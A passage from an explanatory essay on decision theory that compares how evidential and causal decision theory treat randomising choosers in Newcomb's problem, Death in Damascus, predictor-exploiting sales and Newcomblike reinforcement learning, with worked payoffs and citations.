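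The comparison with logarithms is a little unfair to Nozick. A person who uses logarithms still arrives at a definite decision, so the predictor can forecast it and follow the two usual instructions. If she uses a coin that the predictor can't foresee, those instructions don't cover her, and the problem is incomplete without a third. The problem would be just as complete if, instead of denying the prize to coin-tossers, the predictor filled the box for all of them or tossed a coin of its own. Neal's complaint is a good one against the penalty, but it doesn't show that the problem needs no rule for randomisers.

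The penalty also changes what the predictor rewards. Under the two usual instructions, only the predicted act matters, however the chooser arrives at it. Under Nozick's rule, two people can both take only the opaque box and get different amounts, even though the being correctly predicted how each would choose. One gets a million dollars, and the other gets nothing because she tossed a coin first.

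To apply the rule, the being must also be able to tell randomising from ordinary indecision. Nozick's only guidance was the word "consciously". Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, offers a more precise test: a person randomises when she chooses to be less certain about her own action than she could be. In his example, Julie has no idea today what she will order for lunch tomorrow, but she isn't randomising, because she is uncertain only from not having thought about it yet. If she finished deliberating and still didn't know what she would do, she would be randomising. By this test, a woman who changes her mind six times in front of the boxes and then takes one of them has not randomised.

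Zollman's test is clear enough to use, but it depends on what the chooser knows about herself, whereas the predictor's success depends on what it knows about her. The woman who goes by her phone number doesn't know what she will do until she has added up the digits, but a predictor that knew her number and her plan could forecast her choice at once. The waverer isn't randomising, but if a tiny disturbance in her brain determines her choice, the predictor may be able to do no better than guess. Nozick's 1969 rule doesn't apply to her, yet it denies the prize to the woman with the phone number, who is easy to predict.

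A stricter rule could withhold the million from anyone whose choice the predictor can't foresee. That would cover the waverer, but she would lose the money for being undecided, though she tried no trick. It would also change the predictor's task from forecasting everyone's choice to identifying the people who are sure to take one box.

Defenders of Nozick's rule can answer that it keeps attention on the conflict between EDT and CDT without changing what either theory recommends, and that it was never meant to be fair. For a follower of EDT, a foreseen coin toss is worth less than $1,000, far less than one-boxing. A follower of CDT takes the contents of the boxes as settled, so she values any coin at $1,000 × p less than taking both boxes, where p is the chance that the coin leads her to one-box. She would therefore reject the coin under every rule for filling the boxes. The rule matters only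 to people who reason as EDT recommends, and it gives them no reason to abandon one-boxing.

Without the rule, the conflict between EDT and CDT can disappear, as an example of Neal's shows. Suppose that everyone randomises, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee the outcomes, forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. It is right 80% of the time, both among those who take one box and among those who take both. EDT would seem to favour one-boxing at that accuracy. But a woman who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the predictor expects her to one-box, so she knows that the million is there. She also knows that the forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both.

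Nozick's rule gives her no reason to settle on a coin, but it doesn't restore the conflict once she has. If she then believes that the being has noticed, she concludes that the opaque box is empty, and both theories advise her to forget the coin and collect the $1,000.

Neal doubts that choosers need this rule to deter them from randomising. The usual arguments lead firmly to one box or to two, and someone left indifferent can just pick, swayed by some unconscious bias. The standard theory of rational choice partly supports him. As Zollman explains, under that theory a person may toss a coin between two options only when she is indifferent between them, and she never has to. If one option is better, giving the worse one some chance of being chosen can't help.

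That reasoning fails when using a coin affects what she gets. Zollman imagines an acquaintance who offers a guest two cookies, one much larger than the other. He will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and unreasonably modest for taking the small one, but will think well of a guest who flips a coin. Nozick's being, by contrast, penalises people who use a coin. If a predictor were more generous to people who tossed a coin than to people who simply took one box, a follower of EDT would have an ordinary financial reason to toss one.

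## From 1978: hostile predictors and the coin they cannot foresee

A predictor that wants the chooser to lose can give her a reason to randomise. In Newcomb's problem she benefits from only one of the predictor's two possible errors, but against a hostile predictor she benefits from either. If she has a fair coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, she can expect to win half of the time, however well it knows her. Philosophers have used such cases mainly to test CDT, because its followers seem unwilling to pay even a small sum for the coin.

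### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known case in 1978, in the same paper as their version of CDT. A traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, in which he has already written one of the two cities on the basis of a forecast of where she will be. His forecasts are very reliable. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow she dies, and otherwise she survives. With survival worth 10 and death worth 0, the payoffs are:

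| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| She rides to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Unlike two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, neither city is better in both columns, so a traveller who follows CDT needs a probability, q, that Death will be in Damascus. Riding to Aleppo is worth 10q and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − q).

But q depends on what she expects herself to do. If she becomes sure that she will ride to Aleppo, she also becomes nearly sure that Death will be there, and staying looks better. If she then decides to stay, Aleppo looks better. This is called decision instability. A choice is ratifiable if CDT still rates it best for someone who is certain that she will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. But according to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023), Gibbard and Harper held that neither city is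 ratifiable here, and accepted this as the correct result.

EDT gives a stable answer, but it doesn't help the traveller. Whichever city she chooses, her choice is strong evidence that Death will be there, so both choices are worth about 0. If the ride costs something, as in the version Khan analyses, EDT recommends staying in Damascus.

### Deliberating until the options balance

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through a numerical example of CDT deliberation. Their traveller values her life at $1,000, has to pay $1 to flee, and knows that Death is never wrong. If she begins 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899.

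She should not flee at once, because this calculation gives her new information. She tends to do what she calculates to be best, so she is now more likely to flee, and Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. She adjusts her probabilities a little and recalculates, repeating this until she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. At that point the two options are worth the same, and further calculation changes nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius later used it to extend CDT to unstable cases.

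They disagree about what the traveller should do once she reaches the balance. Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe about her own action. Joyce thinks she may go to either city, or toss a coin with any bias she likes. In a 1986 paper, William Harper took the stricter view that she should follow a mixed strategy, choosing each option with the probability it has at the balance. Both his critics and his defenders quote the line that such a person "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". She may not need a coin, because her own indecision can randomise her choice.

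Whether this saves her depends on what Death can foresee. Harper assumes that Death can foresee the odds she will adopt but not the result of the chance device, whether that is a coin or something in her head. She then survives half of the time at even odds, and less often at any other odds because Death could go to the likelier city. Soares and Levinstein assume that she tosses a mental coin whose result Death knows in advance, though she can see no pattern in it. She stays slightly more than half of the time, otherwise flees, and always dies.

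### A coin for sale

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, d, he will toss a fair coin and send the traveller to Aleppo if it lands heads or keep her in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land.

A follower of EDT accepts the coin. Either city is worth about 0 if she chooses it herself, and the coin is worth 5 − d because it gives her an even chance of survival. She would pay any fee below 5, which is half the value she puts on her life.

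A follower of CDT doesn't buy the coin. She values Aleppo at 10q, Damascus at 10(1 − q) and the coin at 5 − d. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. If she is evenly undecided, she thinks she has an even chance of surviving in either city without paying. But as soon as she settles on a city, she expects to find Death there. Ahmed thought that paying for the coin was clearly the rational choice, and concluded that CDT is false.

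### Four versions of Death's powers

Schwarz replied in a blog post with almost the same title, *Dicing with death*. If the traveller is evenly undecided when deliberation ends, something other than reasoning has to settle the matter. To her, the result will look random. Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can foresee this result even though he can't foresee the merchant's coin. Schwarz works out what each theory's followers would average under all four combinations, taking it for the moment that CDT recommends even indecision in each:

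| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the outcome of indecision | Stays undecided: 5 | May pay for the coin: 5 − d |
| The coin only | Stays undecided: 5 | May simply pick a city: 0 |
| The outcome of indecision only | Stays undecided: 0 | Pays for the coin: 5 − d |
| Both | Stays undecided: 0 | Picks a city: 0 |

CDT does better in the first two versions, EDT does better in the third, and they tie in the fourth. Schwarz concludes that the story is a counterexample to EDT in two versions and seems to be a counterexample to CDT in only one.

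That count is generous to CDT, because it lets the follower of CDT remain undecided at no cost, while the follower of EDT can choose only between the two cities and the coin. If she could also remain undecided, and knew that Death couldn't foresee the result, she would value that option at 5 and take it. She would then do as well as the follower of CDT in the first two versions. In those versions, the traveller benefits from a free source of chance that Death can't foresee, and either theory could recommend using one.

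Ahmed's own version, in which Death can foresee the outcome of indecision but not the coin, is harder for CDT, but Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there either. In Skyrms's model, a deliberator compares each option with the value of remaining as undecided as she is. Normally that value is the average of the options' values, weighted by how likely she is to take each. In Ahmed's version it is lower. If she is evenly undecided, she knows that Death will find her, so remaining undecided is worth 0. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and paying for the coin all look better, since she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

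She can't settle on any of these either. If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and vice versa. If she is sure she will pay for the coin, she no longer thinks Death's location depends on a forecast of which city she will be in, so going straight to Aleppo gives her the same even chance of survival and saves the fee. CDT therefore endorses no choice and no state of indecision.

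Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but he thinks it makes some sense. He asks us to imagine that the traveller must give up her arms to use the coin. If she is confident that she will do so, she should notice that she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms. Using the coin may seem obviously right only because neither city is a rational choice and we assume that one of the options must be rational.

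CDT could either give no recommendation in such cases or use an extra rule to rank unstable states. Schwarz points out that if we rank them by their expected value, deciding to use the coin comes out best. CDT could then recommend the same option as Ahmed, but the traveller would want to abandon that option once she was sure of taking it.

### Whether Death's powers make sense

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, offers a fuller defence of CDT, starting from Harper's idea. A traveller who can randomise in her head has no reason to pay a merchant to do it, and if she can't, she can toss the coin she would have paid him. Ahmed's argument therefore works only if Death can foresee the result of her indecision, and Lu asks how he could.

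Death might fit a statistical model to the traveller's past behaviour. However, she has never been in this situation, and her ordinary habits may not show what she will do now. Adding similar past encounters to the story would not help either, because she would be dead if Death had predicted her correctly, and surviving many encounters would give her good reason to doubt his skill.

Death might instead simulate the traveller's reasoning, using a copy with the same beliefs and desires. Lu thinks the copy would reach the same even balance as the traveller and get no further. Lu argues that if the traveller can't know the outcome of her own deliberation, a perfect simulation of it can't reveal the outcome to Death. Lu therefore doubts that anyone could coherently believe they were in Ahmed's story.

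The argument about simulation is too quick, because Death may be able to know what the traveller will choose even when she doesn't. Suppose that whenever she is evenly undecided, she takes the option that comes first in the alphabet. Death can then write down Aleppo. If she noticed this habit, she could predict her choice too, and her indecision would return, but many people have habits that they don't notice. Lu's argument is stronger if a tiny disturbance in the traveller's brain breaks the tie, since a copy of her beliefs and reasoning wouldn't include the disturbance.

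Lu also argues that our intuitions about the coin come from a different kind of case. In Lu's first example, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and expression. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on her hand. She should clearly use it, and CDT implies that she should, because it removes the information the goalkeeper relies on. In the second example, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes, and still saves 99% of penalties. Lu thinks the gadget would now scar her hand without helping her score, and that Ahmed's story is like this second case.

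Someone who favours the coin can describe the second goalkeeper differently. If his record applies to this kicker, she will score about once in a hundred attempts without the gadget. With it she will score half the time, provided he can't foresee what it does. The example repeats the disagreement about Newcomb's problem without settling it.

Lu concedes that followers of CDT would do badly if Ahmed's story were possible and they had no free way to randomise. But Lu blames the situation, since one can always invent a demon that punishes people for reasoning in a particular way. Ahmed's Death treats all travellers alike, and the merchant will sell the coin to any of them, so Death isn't quite that kind of demon.

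### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

A seller can profit from this instability. In a variant on the LessWrong page *Death in Damascus*, the traveller can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. While she thinks she has an even chance of surviving, she values the ticket at $5.50. She buys it if she follows a simple form of CDT in which she doesn't revise her beliefs during the decision. Once she has chosen a city, she expects to die and considers the ticket worthless, so the seller can buy it back for a cent and keep the other 99 cents.

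The traveller was in danger whatever she did, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a follower of CDT loses money despite being free to walk away without loss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

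A follower of CDT assigns probability p₁ to the seller having expected him to buy the first box, and p₂ to the seller having expected him to buy the second. By his estimate, the first box contains $3 with probability 1 − p₁, and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one of them is no more than a half. The corresponding box has at least an even chance of containing $3, so it is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he buys it.

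The seller calculates that whichever box he buys will contain money only 25% of the time. She takes $1 and gives away $0.75 on average, so her expected profit is $0.25. The buyer agrees with her as soon as he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose. Under EDT, he should buy neither.

The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He has lost $0.20, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This assumes that he can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

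The seller could still profit with accuracy well below 75%. If she were right 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT would still value one of them at $1.01 or more, while the seller would pay out about $0.99 on average for each dollar she took.

### When the buyer tosses a coin

The scheme fails against a buyer who chooses a box by flipping a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee. If she expected him to buy one of the boxes, the other contains $3, and the coin leads him to it half the time. He gains $0.50 on average and she loses the same amount.

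Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that under CDT he may toss the coin only if he values the two boxes equally, and even then he may break the tie predictably, such as by alphabetical order. The seller may also be able to prevent a tie by always putting an extra cent in one of the boxes.

The seller could adopt a rule like Nozick's and leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. If he then bought a box, she would keep the whole dollar. But a follower of CDT who suspects that she has predicted he will randomise will think that both boxes are probably empty, so he may not buy.

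In Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest solution, the seller watches the buyer and takes the money out of the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. They also imagine that she could detect the brain activity of someone using a children's counting rhyme to choose. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so under CDT a random purchase is worth about −$1. The buyer therefore doesn't randomise, and buys a box in his usual, predictable way. This works, but it gives the seller more power than the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which can't touch the boxes after making its forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer also outline a version in which the seller doesn't watch the buyer, but raises the possible prizes if he thinks both boxes are likely to be empty.

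Some changes to CDT would protect the buyer without a coin. For example, he could judge each box by the worst of the probabilities he considers reasonable. He would then buy neither box here but still take both in Newcomb's problem.

### Learning against a predictor that knows the odds

Programs that learn by trial and error can run into the same difficulties without any theory of choice. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that have brought the most numerical reward. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the reward also depends directly on the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They call this a Newcomblike decision process. In one of their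 examples, a self-driving car always drives cautiously. Other drivers learn this and cut in front of it, so its trips take longer than they would if it were only sometimes cautious.

In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the program's policy but not which city it will pick on a given day, and he chooses his own city with the same probabilities. If the program goes to Aleppo with probability a, its average reward is

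10 × 2a(1 − a).

This is 0 if the program always goes to the same city, and it reaches its maximum of 5 when a is a half.

Bell and colleagues proved that if the program settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. This means that, given the policy, every action the program still takes has an average reward at least as high as that of any other action. The proof assumes that the program comes to take the actions it rates highest and that its ratings become accurate once its policy has settled. If another action had a higher average reward, the program would eventually rate it higher and move towards it.

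Whether this is good for the program depends on the problem. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time, which is both the best policy and the mixed strategy that Harper recommended. In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing under the same policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. The program learns to two-box and earns 5 a round, although it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

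But the policy may never settle. The paper proves that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the policy, but not that a learner will find one. One common type of learner takes the action it currently rates highest almost every time and tries the others only occasionally. It can't go to each city half of the time, so it never settles against Death. Death also knows which city the learner currently favours, so the learner earns almost nothing.

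Another type, called a softmax learner, takes actions more often the higher it rates them, and becomes more decisive over time. It can keep mixing its actions. In the paper's simulations, it faced a version where a program that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0, so the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times out of three. The learner reliably found this mixture if it became decisive slowly enough. Each speed was tested in at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds.

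They also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that, with probability 1, even a slow softmax learner's policy never settles. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often, but whenever the learner comes close to it, the rewards push it away again.

Rock-paper-scissors may have the same effect when the opponent copies the program's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The program would do best to repeat one move forever and draw every round, but once it does, it learns that another move would win. In five simulated runs, a learner of the first type kept switching moves, staying with each for longer and longer. The authors believe that even the share of rounds it spends on each move never settles, but could not prove it.

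### Betting on the prediction

In a 2014 book, Ahmed described another unstable problem, which he called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or two, but before seeing what is inside, the chooser must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time, and Ahmed assumes that it is right more often than that. The total payoffs are:

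| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

EDT recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, which averages $85 at 80% accuracy.

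A follower of CDT who compares whole plans will reject both plans that bet that the predictor is right, because each pays $50 less than some other plan in both columns. That leaves the two plans that bet against the predictor. Taking one box then pays $75 for certain, and taking both pays more on average only if the chance of a one-boxing forecast is above a half. If she leans towards taking both, she begins to think that the predictor expected this, so taking one looks better, but once she leans towards taking one, taking both looks better again.

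If she instead decides how to bet only after taking the boxes, by CDT she should bet that the predictor was right, since its accuracy is above 75%. She then ends up with one of the plans she had rejected. Ahmed used this to answer a common complaint against one-boxers, that they could have done better whatever the predictor had forecast, since the same complaint applies here to a follower of CDT.

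Neal objects that the problem can't exist without a fantastic predictor, because a follower of CDT who compares whole plans will end up randomising even if the rules forbid it. He imagines that she chooses by pressing a button that switches a display between "1" and "2", as often as she likes. A bell rings when ten minutes are left, but she can't tell exactly when the time will run out. Her choice is whatever the display shows when it does.

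Suppose the display shows "1". The longer she leaves it there, the more she expects to end up taking one box, and so the more likely she thinks it is that the predictor expected this. When that probability passes a half, taking both boxes looks better and she presses the button. The same then happens in reverse, so she keeps switching and the display shows each number about half the time. She can't tell what it will show at the end, so her choice is effectively a coin toss, although she never decided to randomise. Neal counts this as mental randomising, like choosing by the digits of a phone number.

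The predictor could foresee her choice only if it could foresee the exact timing of the last few presses, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. If it can't, it will be right about her only half the time, and the claim that it is right more than 75% of the time will be false in her case. Neal concludes that forbidding randomising here would forbid people to follow CDT, which defeats the purpose of the problem. He thinks only a predictor that simulated her thoughts in great detail could succeed, and he argues that CDT and EDT would then both recommend taking one box and betting that the prediction was right. He also wonders whether such a simulation is possible, since the constant switching could magnify the smallest inaccuracy.

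His chooser fools the predictor but doesn't profit from it. If the predictor is equally likely to expect one box or two, she averages $75, which is $10 less than someone who follows EDT and whose choices it predicts with 80% accuracy.

The argument doesn't cover every follower of CDT. Ahmed also considers a chooser who foresees that she will bet on the predictor's being right and takes this into account when choosing her boxes. If she starts out thinking that the predictor probably expected one-boxing, she takes one box, and otherwise she takes both. Either decision strengthens the belief that led to it, so she has no reason to change her mind. Neal doubts that a first impression should matter so much, but he doesn't develop the objection.

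He suggests checking whether the same argument also shows that the offer of two boxes for $1 each is impossible. It might for human buyers, if their indecision is as hard to predict as he supposes. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer that is a deterministic program whose code the seller has. However often such a program switched its choice, the seller could run a copy beforehand to see which box it would buy.

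## From 2005: what randomising pays when the predictor foresees only the odds

A traveller pursued by Death survives whenever Death's forecast is wrong, so a coin Death can't foresee is bound to help her. In Newcomb's problem, an error helps the chooser only if the predictor expected her to take one box. If the predictor knows that she will use a coin, and knows the odds, but can't tell how the coin will land, then whether she profits depends on how it uses those odds. Nozick's being leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Another predictor might treat a person who is 51% likely to take one box as a one-boxer, or give her a 51% chance of the million.

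Let f(p) be the probability that the opaque box is full for someone who one-boxes with probability p. The predictor can't foresee the toss, so for a given p the contents of the box don't depend on how the coin lands. Her average takings are

$1,000,000 × f(p) + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call a function like f a dependence function. Whether a coin is worth using depends on how steeply f rises. Lowering p by one percentage point earns her another $10 on average from the transparent box, but she loses $10,000 for every percentage point by which it lowers her chance of a full box. She therefore gains by moving towards two-boxing only where f falls by less than a thousandth as much as p.

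### Filling the box in proportion to the odds

Scott Aaronson proposed proportional filling in 2005, in a parenthesis in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. The chance of a full box then equals the chance that she one-boxes, so f(p) = p. She takes one full box with probability p², both boxes with the million inside with probability p(1 − p), and both without it with probability (1 − p)². In the remaining cases she takes one empty box. In dollars, her average is

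1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

Each percentage point she adds to p raises her average payoff by $9,990, so she does best at p = 1 and can't exploit the predictor by randomising. At p = 0.51 she averages $510,490, just over half of what someone who always one-boxes gets.

One reader of the post suggested that flipping a coin would defeat the predictor, since the predictor could no longer be right every time. Aaronson agreed that it couldn't, but replied that it only had to work out the odds. He thought it could do this even for a brain governed by quantum mechanics, if it knew the brain's quantum state.

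A predictor could follow this rule unintentionally, though it may look like another rule invented to frustrate choosers who randomise. Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser once and fills the box if the simulated chooser takes one box. The simulated chooser tosses a simulated coin with the same odds as the real one, but the two coins may land differently. The million is then in the box with probability p.

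A less reliable predictor can work in a similar way. In an example from Cooper and colleagues' paper, the predictor tosses its own coin. It decides at random whether to fill the box if the coin lands heads, and simulates the chooser once if it lands tails. It is then correct 75% of the time for steady one-boxers and steady two-boxers alike. One-boxing averages $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the general form of this rule. For a predictor with accuracy α,

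f(p) = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

The graphs of f and of her average takings are both straight lines, so a mixture can never beat both of the steady choices. With the usual amounts, p = 1 is best when α is above 0.5005, and p = 0 is best when it is below. At exactly 0.5005, she averages $500,500 whatever the value of p. EDT gives the same threshold for people who don't randomise.

Aryal and colleagues tested a program on a version with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, where the accuracy threshold is 0.55. The program compares possible values of p and picks the one with the best expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. Over 1,000 episodes it one-boxed when the accuracy was above the threshold and two-boxed when it was below. Its designers had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the rule, so it had nothing to learn and the result follows from the arithmetic.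 But unlike the learning programs that Bell and colleagues studied, which rated single actions and learned to take both boxes, it rates whole policies, so it counts the greater chance of a full box in favour of one-boxing.

### Filling the box when one-boxing is more likely

A predictor that wanted to be right as often as possible would not copy the odds. It would forecast whichever act was more likely. Against someone with p = 0.75, it would then be right 75% of the time, whereas copying her odds would make it right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If it fills the box whenever p is above one half, she averages

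$1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − p) when p is above one half,

and only $1,000 × (1 − p) otherwise.

Someone who takes one box 51% of the time now averages $1,000,490. This plan comes up repeatedly in online discussions, often with a quantum device so the predictor can't foresee the result. In a simple version, the chooser flips two fair quantum coins and takes both boxes if both land tails and one box otherwise. This makes p = 0.75 and earns her $1,000,250 on average. Both plans are exploits, since the predictor is wrong 49% of the time in the first and 25% in the second, and the chooser earns more than a steady one-boxer.

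There is no best plan of this kind. At p = 0.501 she averages $1,000,499, and at p = 0.5001 she averages $1,000,499.90. But at exactly one half, the box is empty and she averages $500. Her gain over always one-boxing is less than $500, or 0.05% of the million.

Randomising can still earn more when the predictor makes some errors. Suppose it always identifies the more likely act, but one time in a hundred an accident makes it do the opposite of what it intended with the money. A steady one-boxer then averages $990,000 and the woman with two coins $990,250. She is still $250 ahead because the accident is equally likely to happen to either of them. The predictor's skill still matters to someone with a coin, though. If the accident happened half the time, the predictor would in effect be guessing, and she would average $500,250 with the two coins, less than the $501,000 she would average by always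 taking both boxes.

### How little it takes to lose the gain

The chooser with p = 0.51 earns an extra $490 on average from the transparent box. That gain is cancelled if using the coin also raises the chance that the opaque box is empty by 0.00049, about 1 in 2,000. In general, she comes out ahead only if the coin raises that chance by less than 0.001 × (1 − p), which is below 0.0005 for every p above one half.

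A slightly inaccurate reading of her odds creates a much larger risk than this. Suppose the predictor's estimates of p follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. When p is 0.51, the estimate falls below one half about 31% of the time, so she averages only about $692,000. A steady one-boxer faces almost no risk from the same predictor, because its estimate would have to be wrong by 50 points. The 0.51 plan beats steady one-boxing only if the standard deviation is no more than about 0.3 points.

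She could protect herself by staying further from one half. Against a predictor with a standard deviation of two points, her best choice is p = 0.59, which earns about $407 more than steady one-boxing. But she has to know how precise the predictor is to find that value.

She also has to know how sure the predictor must be before it predicts that she will take one box. If it must be at least 99% sure, she can gain at most $10 by randomising, and at p = 0.51 she would find the opaque box empty and average $490. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the threshold is above 0.51 costs her $1,000 on average, about twice what she gains by randomising at p = 0.51.

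Finally, she has to follow the coin, even though under both EDT and CDT she should take both boxes once she has settled on 0.51. If she is going to ignore the coin whenever it lands on "one box", she will always take both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. The plan suits someone who will reliably follow the coin, or who lets a machine toss it and take the boxes for her.

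### Following the majority of several simulations

If a chooser one-boxes with probability p, a predictor that runs one simulation fills the box with probability p. If it ran an unlimited number and followed the majority, it would fill the box whenever p was above one half, because the share of simulated choosers taking one box would settle at p. Neal considers a predictor between these extremes, which can't simulate people perfectly and so runs three simulations and predicts what most of them do. He assumes that the real chooser and the three simulated ones each one-box with probability p, independently of one another.

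The probability that at least two of the three simulated choosers take one box is

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The real chooser averages $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). As p rises, q rises at a rate of 6p(1 − p), so her best p satisfies

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000.

The solution is p = 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. She then averages $1,000,000.08.

The transparent box adds about 17 cents to her average, and the risk of an empty opaque box takes away about 8. The risk is so small because the other two simulated choosers outvote one who takes both boxes, and two coins are very unlikely to come up for both boxes. Neal admits that a gain of eight cents may seem underwhelming, but it is enough to show that randomising can be better than either steady choice.

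The same method works for any odd number of simulations. With five, q rises at a rate of 30p²(1 − p)², and she does best at p = 0.9942. With 101, her best p is about 0.703:

| Number of simulations | Best p | Average payoff at the best p | Average payoff at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $510,490 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $515,488 |
| 5 | 0.9942 | $1,000,003.87 | $519,235 |
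| 101 | 0.703 | about $1,000,287 | about $580,000 |
| Unlimited | just above 0.5 | just under $1,000,500 | $1,000,490 |

As the number of simulations grows, the best p moves towards one half and the gain towards $500. But with 101 simulations, someone who chooses p = 0.51 still finds the opaque box empty about 42% of the time. The predictor would have to run about 27,000 simulations before she earned more on average than by always one-boxing.

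### Whether she would regret the result

Someone who exploits a predictor that goes by the more likely act has a reason to disobey her coin. Neal argues that a person facing three simulations has no such reason, if for all she knows she is one of the simulated choosers and she wants the real one to do well. She thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is real, in which case taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that she is simulated, and her act then matters only if the other two simulated choosers disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If they do, taking one box puts the million in the real box. The advantage of taking one box is therefore

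−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which is the condition for the best p. At p = 0.99983 she expects to do equally well whichever way the coin lands, so she has no reason to disobey it. The balance is also stable, because if she considered a higher p, the simulated choosers would disagree less often and taking both boxes would look better, which would bring p back down. A lower p would have the opposite effect.

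EDT and CDT both use this sum. Neal assumes that she can infer from her odds what the other versions of her are likely to do, and that once she knows the odds, she learns nothing more from the result of her own toss. If she were certain she was real, she should take both boxes under either theory, however the coin landed.

But a chooser can have no regrets about a plan that isn't the best. If she expects every version of herself to take both boxes, p is 0 and the sum is −$250. She is then content to take both boxes too, and the real chooser gets $1,000. The sum is also zero at p = 0.00017, which is the worst plan and averages $999.92, although the slightest change in p would lead her away from it.

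Cooper and colleagues describe a case where both the benefit of randomising and this difficulty are larger. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora keeps silent both times. Each time, Theodora in effect samples three of Dorothea's choices and follows the majority five times out of six. Outcomes are worth between 0 and 5 to Dorothea. Always keeping silent and always testifying are both worth 2.08 on average, while keeping silent with probability 0.88 is worth 2.19. If Dorothea thinks she could be any of the samples, CDT permits this last plan, but it also permits always testifying and the worst possible plan, which is to keep silent with probability 0.36.

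They prove that whenever f depends on a fixed number of independent samples of what the chooser does, CDT permits the plan with the best average payoff, though it may permit other plans too. They extend the result to other smooth rules by treating those rules as if they came from samples.

The extension doesn't cover a predictor that fills the box only when p is above one half, because f then jumps from 0 to 1. At p = 0.7, lowering p slightly doesn't affect whether the box is filled, and it raises her chance of getting the extra $1,000 from taking both. The same is true at 0.6 and at 0.51, so she has reason to keep lowering p until one more small step would cost her the million. Cooper and colleagues show that for some rules with jumps, no reasonable way of estimating whether one is a simulation will always lead CDT to permit the best plan.

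### What EDT and CDT recommend under each rule

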